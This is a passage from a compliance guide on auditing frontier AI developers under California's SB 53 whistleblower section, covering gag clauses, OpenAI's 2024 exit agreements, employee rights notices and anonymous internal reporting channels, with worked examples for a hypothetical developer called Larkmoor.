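
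The result can be reversed for clauses about trade secrets, because section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets and section 1107.1 does not. A developer could argue that section 1102.5 does not protect a disclosure containing trade secrets, and that the disclosure therefore falls outside subdivision (b) too. A clause that forbids sharing trade secrets with anyone, including the Attorney General, can therefore fail subdivision (a) and arguably pass subdivision (b).

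### Clauses that discourage reports without forbidding them

Few companies would openly forbid staff to contact the Attorney General. More often, a clause imposes a condition or burden on doing so, and it is uncertain whether such a clause "prevents" a disclosure. No California court appears to have settled the meaning of "prevent" in section 1107.1 or "preventing" in section 1102.5.

In the closest decision, the California Court of Appeal's *Doe v. Google, Inc.* (2020), current and former workers alleged that Google's confidentiality rules kept them from reporting legal violations to managers, private attorneys and government officials. The trial court dismissed these claims because it found that federal labour law displaced them, but the appeal court let them proceed. It described the state laws involved, including section 1102.5, as establishing "an employee anti-gag rule", and wrote that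 California disapproves of such policies because they "interfere with" employees' right to raise problems. "Interfere" is broader than "prevent", which helps employees. But the court was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so it took the workers' allegations as true and did not rule on whether Google's rules had prevented anyone from reporting violations.

A company defending a milder clause can point to statutes with broader wording. Counsel Stack's *California § 1002.5* reproduces a section of the Code of Civil Procedure that forbids settlement terms "prohibiting, preventing, or otherwise restricting" a worker from returning to the same employer. The company could argue that legislators who wanted section 1107.1 to cover mere restrictions would have written it that way. (Rule 21F-17, the federal rule on reports to the securities regulator, uses the wider word "impede".)

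Contracts restrain speech through fear of consequences. Even a flat ban works by exposing the speaker to a lawsuit or the loss of money. If "prevents" excluded terms that work this way, it would exclude every contract, yet the legislature deliberately added contracts to the list. Section 1107.1 also requires judges considering a temporary injunction to weigh the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. That requirement concerns remedies and does not define "prevents", but it shows that legislators regarded discouragement as a harm.

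A subtler defence is that the clause prevents nothing because courts would refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower. *Erhart v. BofI*, a federal case in southern California, gives some support to the claim about enforcement. A bank sued a former employee who had copied its documents and, he alleged, given information to the government. JD Supra reported that he relied on section 1102.5 and several federal laws. According to Orrick's *Whistleblower’s Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017), the court found that whistleblower law would protect the alleged communications to the government and defeat the bank's contract claim over them. The court was even willing to consider protection for emailing a spreadsheet of customers' social security numbers to his mother.

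But if unenforceability were a defence, subdivision (a) would forbid almost nothing, since the clauses it bans are the ones a court would refuse to enforce. The case also suggests that relying on a judge is a poor safeguard. It began in 2015, and the S.D. Cal.'s *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020) shows that both Erhart's claims and the bank's were still being litigated five years later, with the court granting each side part of what it asked for. An employee who foresees five years of litigation may well keep quiet, however good the defence.

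The most workable test is whether a covered employee could make the report, to the recipient they choose and when they choose, without breaching the document or losing anything under it. On that test:

- **A duty to notify the company first** is a failure. It forbids an unannounced report, and subdivision (a) protects unannounced reports. It also defeats the point of the Attorney General's confidential hotline.
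- **A duty to report internally first** is a failure for the same reason. The statute lists four recipients and does not rank them.
- **A duty to notify the company afterwards** is a legal risk. It forbids no report, but the employee knows that making one will mean identifying themselves.
- **A loss of shares, severance pay or other benefits** is a failure if a protected report can trigger it. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether it "prevents" anything, because it retaliates.

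The effect of a general warning that "unauthorised disclosure may lead to dismissal" depends on what "unauthorised" means. If neither the policy nor any other document excludes protected reports from the term, a careful employee will assume that it covers them, and the auditor should too.

### Agreements signed before 2026

Many agreements in a developer's files will predate section 1107.1. If Larkmoor signed a confidentiality agreement with an engineer in 2023, it did not "enter into" that agreement in 2026, and California courts presume that a new law does not apply to past conduct unless the legislature clearly intended it to. But if Larkmoor sends the engineer a warning letter in March 2026 for contacting the Attorney General, it has enforced a silencing contract after the law took effect, and the age of the contract is no defence.

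The 2023 agreement is the difficult case because it is still in force, but Larkmoor has done nothing with it since the law took effect. The engineer may still reread it and decide to stay silent. The law's four verbs do not include "maintain" or "keep in force". The Code of Civil Procedure section on settlements voids offending terms only in agreements "entered into on or after January 1, 2020". Section 1107.1 has no such date rule and does not declare any terms void. An employee could argue that the legislature knew how to exempt older agreements and chose not to. The company has the stronger argument on the wording, because leaving an agreement untouched involves none of the four acts. No court appears to have ruled on the question, so the auditor should record a legal risk.

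The bar covers more agreements than a company may think. A new hire who signs the 2023 template in 2026 enters into a 2026 contract. So does an employee who accepts a promotion letter or share grant that year if it reaffirms earlier confidentiality duties. A 2024 code of conduct becomes a 2026 document if the company revises it in 2026, and arguably if the company makes staff acknowledge it again. Sending an exit letter that "reminds" someone of their continuing obligations is at least arguably enforcement. For each old agreement, the auditor should look for any later document that mentions it.

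Read literally, subdivision (a) also forbids enforcing a contract that prevents protected reports, whatever the employee has done. On that reading, Larkmoor could not enforce an overbroad agreement even against an engineer who sold its model weights to a rival. A court would probably enforce the lawful part and ignore the rest, especially if the contract has a clause that allows this. But developers still have a practical reason to fix old agreements, since an overbroad clause could complicate an otherwise strong case against a thief.

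The best fix is a signed amendment. A notice that the company will not enforce the old clause against protected reports is quicker and helps a good deal, but an employee may find it harder to hold the company to a one-sided promise.

### Whether a general exception repairs a broad clause

Most confidentiality agreements of this kind combine a broad ban with a sentence that preserves legal rights, and developers will usually rely on that sentence. Google, for example, stated in its rules that they were not meant to limit employees' right to discuss working conditions with each other or to communicate with government agencies about violations of law. The workers in *Doe v. Google* alleged that this exception was meaningless because in practice the company threatened people for disclosing anything. The California Court of Appeal let their claims proceed, but it decided the appeal on federal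 labour law, so the ruling is not authority that such an exception fails. It suggests, however, that a written exception may not end a case if the employer's conduct contradicts it.

Even a sincere exception may cover too little. Google's exception, applied to section 1107.1, would leave out dangers that break no law, so it would not help an employee who wanted to report one to a manager or a federal agency. Wording that California itself prescribes has the same gap. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2022), a law firm's guide to the state's employment law, describes a rule that makes certain agreements unenforceable unless they preserve the employee's right to disclose conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. Many developers will have copied the required sentence into their separation agreements. Because that sentence covers TFAIA violations but not lawful dangers, an agreement that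 includes it passes four of the eight statements but can still fail the other four.

Some exceptions are circular, such as "nothing in this agreement limits rights that cannot be waived by law". Under contract law, an agreement with this sentence probably prevents no protected report, because the agreement gives way whenever the law requires. But an engineer can apply the sentence only if they already know what section 1107.1 protects, and the ban beside it is far easier to understand. The auditor should record a legal risk, and a failure if there is also evidence that the company has treated protected reports as breaches.

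The location of an exception matters as much as its wording. An exception that applies to "this section" does nothing for the next section, and one that applies to "this agreement" does nothing for the confidentiality agreement that the employee signed on their first day. A sufficient exception could read:

> Nothing in this or any other agreement or policy limits your right to report a danger to safety or a suspected breach of any law to any government authority, a manager, or a colleague who can act on it. You do not need our permission to report, you do not have to tell us, and you will lose nothing by reporting.

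This wording has the advantage of protecting more than the statute does, because "safety danger" has no threshold of 50 casualties. An exception that copied the statute's definition of catastrophic risk would be accurate, but an employee would need a lawyer to use it.

### The evidence and its limits

| Document | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Templates with version dates | What the developer asked people to sign, and from when | Which version a particular person signed, or what they negotiated |
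| Signed copies | The terms that bind a named person, and the date | Whether another document changes those terms, or how the company uses them |
| Codes of conduct and confidentiality policies | The standing rules and their latest revision | What managers tell staff in practice |
| Separation agreements | The terms on leaving, and whether they revive older duties | What the company said to obtain the signature |
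| Share plans and grant agreements | Whether shares depend on silence or on signing a release | Whether the company has ever cancelled any |
| Cease-and-desist letters | That the company enforced a term, against whom and over what | If there are none, that nobody felt threatened |
| Requests for permission to disclose | That staff thought they needed permission, and what answer they got | How many people stayed silent without asking |

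An auditor should ask how many times employees have requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities or the Attorney General, and whether the developer allowed each disclosure. Lists of documents for an audit often omit these requests. Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about them in a letter, which covered requests since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. Even one request shows that an employee read the rules as requiring consent, which is better evidence of the rules' effect than a lawyer's opinion of the wording.

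The auditor should read cease-and-desist letters most carefully, because one letter about a protected report is enough for a failure. Finding no letters is weak evidence of compliance, since a company has no reason to send them if a clause in its agreements has already scared everyone into silence. The auditor should also ask for the emails and letters that accompany exit agreements, and interview some people who have left, after the company promises in writing not to treat their answers as a breach.

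An auditor usually doesn't need to read every signed copy. At Larkmoor, the auditor could read one signed copy of each template version, every agreement with negotiated changes, and every separation agreement that a person on the register has signed since 1 January 2026. The auditor should then match the signing dates of all 310 covered employees to the template versions. This can catch errors that a review of current templates would miss, such as an employee signing the 2023 text in February 2026.

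### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former staff to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces the passage. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, had refused to sign. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, he risked shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth and that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million.

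The paperwork from OpenAI (2024) consisted of an exit letter and a "General Release". The letter told departing employees that their share agreements required them to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units (shares they had already earned). The release became void if they did not sign it within seven days.

Within a week of the Vox report, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork and to release former employees from them "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The company said it would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which restrict former staff from recruiting its employees or approaching its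 business contacts. Press reports of the announcement mentioned no change to the release's confidentiality terms.

| Term in the 2024 paperwork | Covered by the May 2024 retreat? | Result if OpenAI used it today |
|---|---|---|
| Sign the release or lose vested units | Yes | No breach by itself, because it punishes a refusal to sign and not a report |
| No disparaging statements to any third party | Yes, unless mutual | Legal risk for reports to authorities; no breach for the press and public |
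| No disclosure of proprietary information without the chief operating officer's written consent | No | Failure for dangers that break no law |
| OpenAI may recover the units after a breach | Yes, for vested units | Failure wherever a protected report would count as the breach |
| Prompt written notice to the company of any court or agency order to disclose | Not expressly | Legal risk |
| Secrecy about the release's own terms | No | Outside subdivision (a); legal risk under (b) |
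| Release of past whistleblowing claims | No | Outside both subdivisions; a question for a lawyer |

The third row is the most important. The ban on disclosing proprietary information covered policies, practices and operational procedures, and on its own it would plainly fail because it required the company's consent for a report to the Attorney General. But another paragraph said that nothing in the release stopped the employee from filing charges with a state or federal agency, or from giving information in a claim, hearing or investigation before one. That covers a complaint about a TFAIA violation fairly well. It does not naturally cover a first warning about a danger that breaks no law, because there is nothing to charge and no investigation to give information to. OpenAI could argue that the sentence was loosely drafted and was meant to cover all contact with agencies. The release did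 mention "communicating with any government agencies" elsewhere, but only as an exception to the duty to arbitrate disputes.

The release had a second weakness. It stated that the confidentiality agreement each employee had signed on joining remained in full force. The exception for agencies therefore did not extend to that older agreement, which needed its own exception. Today a paragraph like that would also reaffirm an old agreement in a new contract. Kokotajlo refused to sign the release, but he wrote afterwards that he was still not completely free to speak because of what he had signed when he joined.

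The secrecy term shows why subdivision (b) matters. Someone who showed the Attorney General an unlawful gag clause would be reporting a breach of the Labor Code, which is neither a catastrophic danger nor a TFAIA violation. Subdivision (a) does not protect that report, but section 1102.5 does, so a contract that blocked it would breach subdivision (b). The release again had partial exceptions, including one for "protected rights", so the result is a legal risk and not a failure.

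All these results depend on reading section 1107.1 as still protecting people who have just left. The release took effect on the date of the last signature or the final day of employment, whichever came later, and its opening words described the employment as already over.

Altman apologised and wrote that he had not known about the provision on cancelling shares. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested otherwise, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. The dispute does not affect an audit under subdivision (a), because the ban does not require knowledge or intent. An agreement would fail even if the chief executive had not known what it contained, though his ignorance would be worth recording as a weakness in how the company approves its contracts.

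The shares came from a separate company, Aestas Management Company, whose agreements contained the 60-day condition. A reviewer who asked only for OpenAI's confidentiality agreements would have missed the threat. But OpenAI wrote the exit letter and was the party to the release, so its own acts would be enough for subdivision (a).

The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics* reports that OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024. They alleged that the company made employees give up whistleblower compensation and get authorisation before reporting to authorities. The release partly supports both allegations. It required consent, though with the exception for agencies, and it made employees waive money from claims an agency pursued on their behalf. The complaint also concerned other agreements,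 so the release alone cannot prove or disprove it.

OpenAI's fix was hard to verify from outside. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, but found only five who had publicly confirmed their release. An auditor would want the full list of signatories, the message each one received, and the names of those with mutual clauses. Anthropic had used similar non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones. By January 2026, a Future of Life Institute index gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating explicitly that such agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta and xAI scored 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores measure public statements, which an auditor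 still has to check against signed agreements.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI (11) and Google DeepMind (two) published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower law did not help, they wrote, because it focused on illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet regulated. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

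SB 53 addresses the letter's complaint about lawful risks for covered employees, but it grants less of what the letter asked companies to promise. The signatories wanted companies not to prohibit criticism over risks in any agreement, or take away vested benefits because of it, regardless of who hears the criticism. Subdivision (a) protects such criticism only when it is made to the four listed recipients. The signatories also wanted an anonymous channel through which current and former employees could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 requires only an internal process, and only at large developers.

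Under their other two principles, companies would let staff raise risk-related concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets, and would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Neither principle is an audit criterion under section 1107.1. A developer's contract can forbid both kinds of disclosure, provided it still lets staff report to the four recipients in subdivision (a) and the wider list in section 1102.5.

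## Checking that employees were told of their rights

Even a perfect whistleblowing exception in a confidentiality agreement does little for an employee who has never heard of section 1107.1. Subdivision (d) requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to give all covered employees "a clear notice" of their rights and responsibilities under the section. Luskin, who criticises much of SB 53, credits it with recognising that employees need to be educated about whistleblowing. The notice requirement is the easiest duty in section 1107.1 to audit, because the auditor can count who should have received a notice and who did.

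### Either route is enough

Subdivision (d), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, gives the developer two ways to inform covered employees of their rights. The first is to keep a notice on display at all times in any workplace it maintains, make sure that every new covered employee receives an equivalent notice, and make sure that covered employees who work remotely receive one periodically. The second is to send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that all of them receive and acknowledge it.

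The statute allows "either" route, but some summaries written for employers get this wrong. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells companies to notify "all employees", and presents posting and a yearly acknowledged notice as if both were compulsory. An auditor using a checklist based on that summary would wrongly report a breach because Larkmoor has no posters, even if every covered employee had acknowledged a yearly notice. The auditor would also wrongly report a breach because Larkmoor didn't notify the 2,090 employees outside its register.

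The phrase "all employees" may be a leftover from an early draft. The California Legislature's February 2025 version of the bill required notice to all employees, though it also let the developer choose how to give it. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Stubbs Alderton & Markiles in the National Law Review, describes the notice duty correctly but wrongly extends the internal reporting process to all frontier developers. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit Within California's TFAIA* omits the notice duty and gives large developers a duty to train employees, which section 1107.1 does not contain. Because these summaries contain errors, auditors should take their criteria from the statute.

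Following one of the routes is necessary, but it may not be enough. Under *SB 1047*, SB 53's vetoed predecessor, a developer that followed either route would have been "presumed to be in compliance". SB 53 has no such presumption. It requires a clear notice, "including by" one of the routes, so displaying a poster that nobody can understand does not meet the requirement.

The auditor should ask the company to state in writing which route it relies on. A developer with posters in some of its offices and acknowledgements from most of its staff has completed neither route, so it does not comply, but it may believe that it does unless it has to choose one.

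### What a clear notice contains

SB 53 prescribes no wording. A covered employee who reads the notice should learn at least:

- that the company treats them as a covered employee;
- that they may report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law, as well as any violation of the TFAIA, and need reasonable cause but not proof;
- who may receive the report, including the number of the Attorney General's hotline;
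- that no policy or agreement may stop the report or punish them for it, and that no contract may block a report that section 1102.5 protects;
- how to use the anonymous process, if the developer is large enough to need one;
- that they can go to court if the company retaliates.

It is unclear what "responsibilities" means, because section 1107.1 doesn't oblige employees to report anything. The word probably refers to the conditions for protection, such as having reasonable cause and choosing a listed recipient. LawAI points out that someone who uses the anonymous process in good faith, but without reasonable cause, has no retaliation claim under subdivision (a) if their identity comes out. A notice should explain this, and it should not invent duties. For example, "you are responsible for raising concerns internally first" misstates the law.

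California has a model text for its general whistleblower law, but apparently not for section 1107.1. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Workplace Postings*, the state's list of compulsory notices, includes a general whistleblower poster that every employer must display, but has no entry for section 1107.1. *Information on New 2026 Wage and Hour Laws* (2025), a letter to employers from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, mentions a template for a different yearly notice but does not mention SB 53. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services could also publish a model, so the auditor should check their websites before recording that none exists.

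The auditor should record a failure if a developer relies on the general poster alone, which some developers may assume is enough. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2299* (2024), an employer that displays the state's model poster meets its posting duty under the general law, but not under section 1107.1. The model, the California Labor Commissioner's Office's *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, gives the hotline number and explains section 1102.5 well. But it describes a whistleblower as someone who reports a breach of law or unsafe working conditions, so a safety researcher worried about a lawful danger to the public would conclude that they had no protection.

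OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) comes closer. It tells staff that they are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company first. It names the TFAIA and says they can use the Attorney General's hotline for "reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues", which covers dangers that break no law, a category missing from the state poster. As a notice under subdivision (d), it would still have gaps, because it doesn't explain who is a covered employee or that the law forbids contracts that block these reports. It also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct without stating an exception there, so an employee has to read on to the passage about outside authorities to learn that a report is allowed. Publishing a policy also doesn't by itself follow either route. OpenAI may well give its covered employees a separate notice, and an auditor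 would need to see it.

To test whether the notice is clear, the auditor can show it to a few covered employees and ask whether they could tell the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, and whether they would need permission. If several get the answers wrong, the notice is unclear, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

### Evidence for each route

| What the developer must show | Evidence | Typical failure |
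|---|---|---|
| Posting: a notice on display at all times in each workplace | List of offices, dated photographs, inspection records | All the photographs date from the week before the audit, or a new office has no poster |
| Posting: an equivalent notice to each new covered employee | Onboarding packs with version dates, records of transfers | New hires get the pack, but people who transfer to a covered job do not |
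| Posting: a periodic notice to remote staff | Mailing lists, sent emails, intranet logs by name | The notice is on the intranet, but nobody sent it to anyone |
| Yearly: a written notice to each covered employee | The text as sent, the mailing list and date, reports of undelivered mail | The mailing list came from an old register |
| Yearly: receipt and acknowledgement by all | A log with each person's name, the date and the version of the notice | The log records who opened the email, not who acknowledged the notice |

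The statute requires the notice to be posted "at all times", but a photograph proves only that it was up on one day. Monthly photographs, or a check for the notice in the facilities team's regular inspections, would support a finding for the whole year. SB 53 doesn't specify where in a workplace the notice must hang or how large the print must be. Auditors can use the state's rules for other posters as a guide. Those posters must hang in a place employees often use, where they can read them easily during the workday, and the general whistleblower poster must have lettering larger than 14 point.

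An intranet page probably can't replace a poster, because the statute refers to displaying the notice "within" a workplace. For remote staff, the page helps only if they receive it, so the auditor needs a log showing that each person opened it or an email that delivered it. SB 53 doesn't define how often "periodically" is, but once a year is a sensible minimum because the statute's alternative to posting is a yearly notice. It is safest to treat people who split their week between home and office as remote.

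The yearly route requires more proof. The notice must be both "received" and "acknowledged", and an email read receipt shows only that it was received. *New Laws Enacted in 2025 Impacting California Employers* (2026), a guide for employers, suggests read receipts as a simple method and individual acknowledgements as the cautious one for the Workplace Know Your Rights Act, a separate California law that requires a yearly notice to every employee. Under section 1107.1, a developer on the yearly route must get at least the individual acknowledgements.

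The developer must also "ensure" that employees acknowledge the notice. Sending three reminders to someone on parental leave isn't enough if that person never acknowledges it, because the statute has no exception for people on leave. If an employee refuses to acknowledge the notice, the developer's best option is to follow the posting route as well, which requires no acknowledgements.

Section 1107.1 doesn't specify how long the developer must keep these records. According to BCLP's *Workplace Know Your Rights Notice Requirement for California Employers Goes Into Effect*, employers must keep records of the Know Your Rights notice, including the date they gave it, for three years. The same period would be reasonable here. If a developer has deleted its logs, the auditor should record insufficient evidence, because the developer may well have sent the notices.

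Many developers will already have a mailing that can include the notice of Californian rights. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), the EU's code of practice for AI models lists a yearly reminder of the company's whistleblower policy as an example of healthy risk culture. A developer can send the notice with that reminder, provided that the acknowledgement clearly covers the notice.

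### Reconciling Larkmoor's acknowledgements

Larkmoor relies on the yearly notice option. Its register lists 310 covered employees on 31 December 2026. In March it sent a notice to 298 of them, and 283 acknowledged it. The 12 who were not sent the notice joined the company or moved into covered jobs after March.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| On the register at year end | 310 |
| Received the notice and acknowledged it | 283 |
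| Sent the notice but did not acknowledge it | 15 |
| Joined later and received no notice | 12 |
| Exceptions (15 + 12) | 27 |

The compliance rate is 283 out of 310, or 91.3%. This is a failure, because the statute says "all". The rate is still worth reporting because it shows how serious the failure is and whether it is shrinking from year to year. Larkmoor's dashboard might show 95%, because it divides 283 by the 298 people on the mailing list. That figure leaves out the 12 people missing from the list, whose cases are the most serious.

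A company could dispute those 12. Only the posting route expressly mentions new employees, and "at least once each year" might give a developer twelve months from each person's start date to send the notice. The better reading is that the 12 are exceptions, because subdivision (d) opens by requiring notice to all covered employees, and these people were working without one. Larkmoor fails on either reading, since 15 other employees never acknowledged the notice. "Each year" is also ambiguous about the gap between notices. A developer that sends them in March 2026 and December 2027 has sent one in each calendar year but left its staff 21 months without a reminder. A maximum gap of twelve months is safer.

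An auditor short of time might check a random sample of 25 people. The chance that all 25 come from the 283 without a problem is:

283/310 × 282/309 × … × 259/286 ≈ 0.09

So the auditor would wrongly pass Larkmoor about 9% of the time, because the sample would contain no exceptions. Sampling is much less reliable when there are few exceptions. If Larkmoor had missed only one person, a sample of 25 would leave that person out about 92% of the time, yet one missed person is enough for a breach.

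A full reconciliation avoids this risk and takes little longer. The auditor obtains the register, the mailing list and the acknowledgement log, matches them by employee number, and lists everyone on the register who is missing from either of the other two. Comparing totals is not enough, as with the register itself. The auditor should also ask for the names of covered employees who left during the year, because a year-end register won't include someone who worked in a covered job from January to November without receiving a notice.

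The result depends on whom the register lists. Larkmoor has 700 covered employees on the broad reading of that term. If nobody outside the register received a notice, the rate falls to 283 out of 700, or about 40%. On the narrow reading, Larkmoor has 90 covered employees, and the rate could be from 70% to 100%, depending on how many of the 27 exceptions are safety researchers. The auditor should report 91.3% as the finding and 40% as a legal risk, and state which reading each figure is based on.

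Posters would have protected Larkmoor better against this dispute, because anyone in the office can read them, whether or not the company thinks they are covered. If Larkmoor had displayed a notice in every office all year and emailed it to remote staff in March, it could rely on the posting route. The 15 missing acknowledgements would then not matter, as long as any remote workers among the 15 had received the email. The 12 joiners would still be exceptions, because that route requires an equivalent notice to each new covered employee.

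### A notice that contradicts the contract

In February 2026, a Larkmoor engineer signs an agreement based on an old template that forbids any outside disclosure without the company's written consent. In March she acknowledges a company notice that contradicts the agreement by stating that she may report a danger to the Attorney General without permission.

The contract still violates subdivision (a) despite the notice. The company could argue that the notice waived the consent requirement, but a notice that only describes the law does not commit the company to waiving that requirement, and many agreements can be changed only by signed amendment.

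Whether the notice is "clear" depends on its wording. If it states that it applies regardless of what the employee has signed, she knows which document to follow, and the auditor can pass it. If it doesn't mention her agreement, she has to guess which document to follow, and the auditor should record a legal risk. A notice that describes her rights as "subject to your confidentiality obligations" fails, because it wrongly tells her that the contract overrides those rights.

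To find these conflicts, the auditor must compare each version of the notice with each version of the agreement. If Larkmoor's 310 covered employees have signed three versions of the agreement and received two versions of the notice, the auditor has only six combinations to check at most, plus any individually negotiated agreements.

The acknowledgement form needs the same scrutiny. Companies often add a line such as "I confirm that I will continue to comply with my confidentiality agreement". If the agreement dates from 2023 and has no exception for protected reports, that line arguably renews it as a 2026 contract. In that case, each of the 283 acknowledgements Larkmoor collected to comply with subdivision (d) would be a new breach of subdivision (a).

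## Checking the anonymous internal reporting process

Employees who know their rights may still be afraid to report under their own names, so subdivision (e) of section 1107.1 requires large frontier developers to run "a reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. Almost all the evidence of whether such a process works is inside the company, in access settings, case logs and board papers, so an auditor can learn much less from the policies that developers publish.

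### What subdivision (e) requires

| Step | Criterion | Where the wording leaves doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous submission | A covered employee can report a catastrophic danger or a TFAIA violation to the company without revealing who they are | How hard it must be for the company to find out anyway |
| Monthly update | Every month, the company tells the reporter how its investigation stands and what it has done in response | When each month starts |
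| Quarterly sharing | At least once a quarter, officers and directors receive the disclosures and the company's responses | Whether a summary, or a board committee, is enough |
| Exclusion of the accused | No officer or director receives a report that accuses them of wrongdoing | Whether the law forbids sharing it or merely stops requiring it |

An update has to cover both the status of the investigation and the actions taken. "Your report remains under review" covers only the status. If the company has done nothing yet, it should say so in the update, because the employee who made the report may be deciding whether to go to the Attorney General. According to LawAI, one of the main benefits of the updates is that an employee who finds the response inadequate can take the matter outside the company.

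Officers and directors must receive the "disclosures and responses" themselves, so a slide that reads "two safety concerns received, both closed" is not enough. But the full text of a report can reveal its author through its style or a detail that few people know. A sensible way to meet the duty is to provide a summary that keeps the allegation, the evidence and the response but omits such clues. The auditor should compare a few summaries with the originals, because whoever removes the clues can also understate the danger.

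The statute refers to officers and directors in general and doesn't mention committees. A listed company may already send anonymous accounting complaints to its audit committee, as US securities law requires, and may add safety reports to the same agenda. If the other directors never see the safety reports, the auditor should record a legal risk.

In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, when a report accuses an officer or director, the duty to share it "shall not apply with respect to that officer or director". Read literally, this removes the duty to share the report with the accused person but does not prohibit sharing it, so a company that sent its chief scientist a report accusing them might not breach that sentence. Such a process would be hard to call reasonable, though, and the auditor can record a failure on that ground.

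Someone also has to spot the accusation before the accused person reads it. If every report goes to the general counsel's inbox, a report about the general counsel reaches them before anyone can exclude them. A better form includes a question about who is involved, and the report is routed around those people. Some accusations name nobody, such as "Whoever approved the June release had seen the failed test", which is an accusation against the person who signed the release.

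### How a company can answer someone it cannot identify

SB 53 requires the company to send monthly updates to employees who report anonymously, so the reporting channel must let the company reply without knowing who they are. A letterbox, a voicemail line or a web form with no reply function can receive reports but can't carry these updates. An auditor can therefore fail a one-way channel without deciding what counts as a "reasonable" process under the law.

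Two-way channels let a company reply to an anonymous reporter through a shared mailbox. The reporter opens a web page, usually run by an outside vendor, writes the report and chooses a password. The system issues a case number. The company's case handlers type their reply into the case, and the reporter later logs in with the number and password to read it. They can exchange questions and documents for months without the handlers learning who the reporter is. Telephone versions work similarly, with an operator who gives the caller a case number to quote when they call back. A reporter who loses the number has to start again, because the company can't send a reminder.

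The company can't make the reporter log in to read an update. Posting the update on time should be enough, because subdivision (e), unlike the rule on yearly notices, doesn't require acknowledgement.

Employees usually lose their anonymity through something outside the reporting system itself. They may have to reach the form through the company's single sign-on, which records their names. Security software on a work laptop may log every page its user visits, and an attached document may contain the name of the person who saved it. OpenAI tells its staff that it has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports on its Integrity Line. That promise is valuable, but it covers the reporting system, and laptops and office networks keep their own records. An auditor should ask the security team what those records contain and whether anyone is allowed to search them for visits to the reporting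 page.

### Benchmarks for a "reasonable" process

SB 53 doesn't define "reasonable", and no court appears to have done so for this section. Auditors can borrow from published guidance. The best known is ISO 37002:2021, an international standard with guidelines for receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding whistleblowing cases. The International Chamber of Commerce and the anti-corruption group Transparency International have published their own guidelines. None of these is law in California, and a company can depart from all of them without breaching section 1107.1.

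The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, condenses ISO 37002, the Chamber's guidelines and the EU Whistleblower Directive into a checklist, with some items added for AI. Several of its 29 items suit a review of subdivision (e):

- written acknowledgement of a report within seven days;
- an impartial recipient, ideally one attached to the board;
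- investigators who are independent of the department concerned and understand AI safety;
- a separate route for reports about senior executives;
- a secure case system with a full audit trail, and a rule on how long to keep files (typically five to seven years);
- checks for retaliation for at least 12 months after a case closes.

An auditor should fail a company over a missing item only if the gap leaves employees without something the statute entitles them to, such as an investigation that the accused person doesn't control. The auditor should record other gaps, such as acknowledging a report on the ninth day, as observations in the audit report and name the benchmark used.

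A process run by the legal department is harder to judge. LawAI warns that in-house lawyers owe their duty to the company and not to the whistleblower, which could deter people from reporting. It has the same worry about putting an executive in charge who might be the subject of a report. Nothing in SB 53 forbids either arrangement, and lawyers are well placed to recognise a TFAIA violation. CEB's guidance for lawyers recommends keeping detailed logs of complaints and investigations, but also considering legal privilege, which lets a company keep communications with its lawyers secret. If the only record of a case is in a privileged file, the company may be unable to show an auditor that it sent the required updates. It should keep a plain log of dates and actions outside that file.

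### Small groups and attempts to identify the reporter

Even if the reporting channel is fully anonymous, the contents of a report can identify its sender. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only covered employees can use the channel. If a report describes a test that 40 of Larkmoor's covered employees worked on, and quotes a remark from a meeting that six of those 40 attended, the company can narrow the likely senders to six people. Opening the channel to the whole workforce makes vague reports harder to trace but wouldn't help protect the sender of this one.

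Secrecy inside the company makes anonymous reporters easier to identify. Under a July 2026 change to its safety framework, Anthropic must share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them. The company cited sensitivity and growth. Anyone who reports a concern about a passage that appears only in the unredacted version now belongs to a much smaller group.

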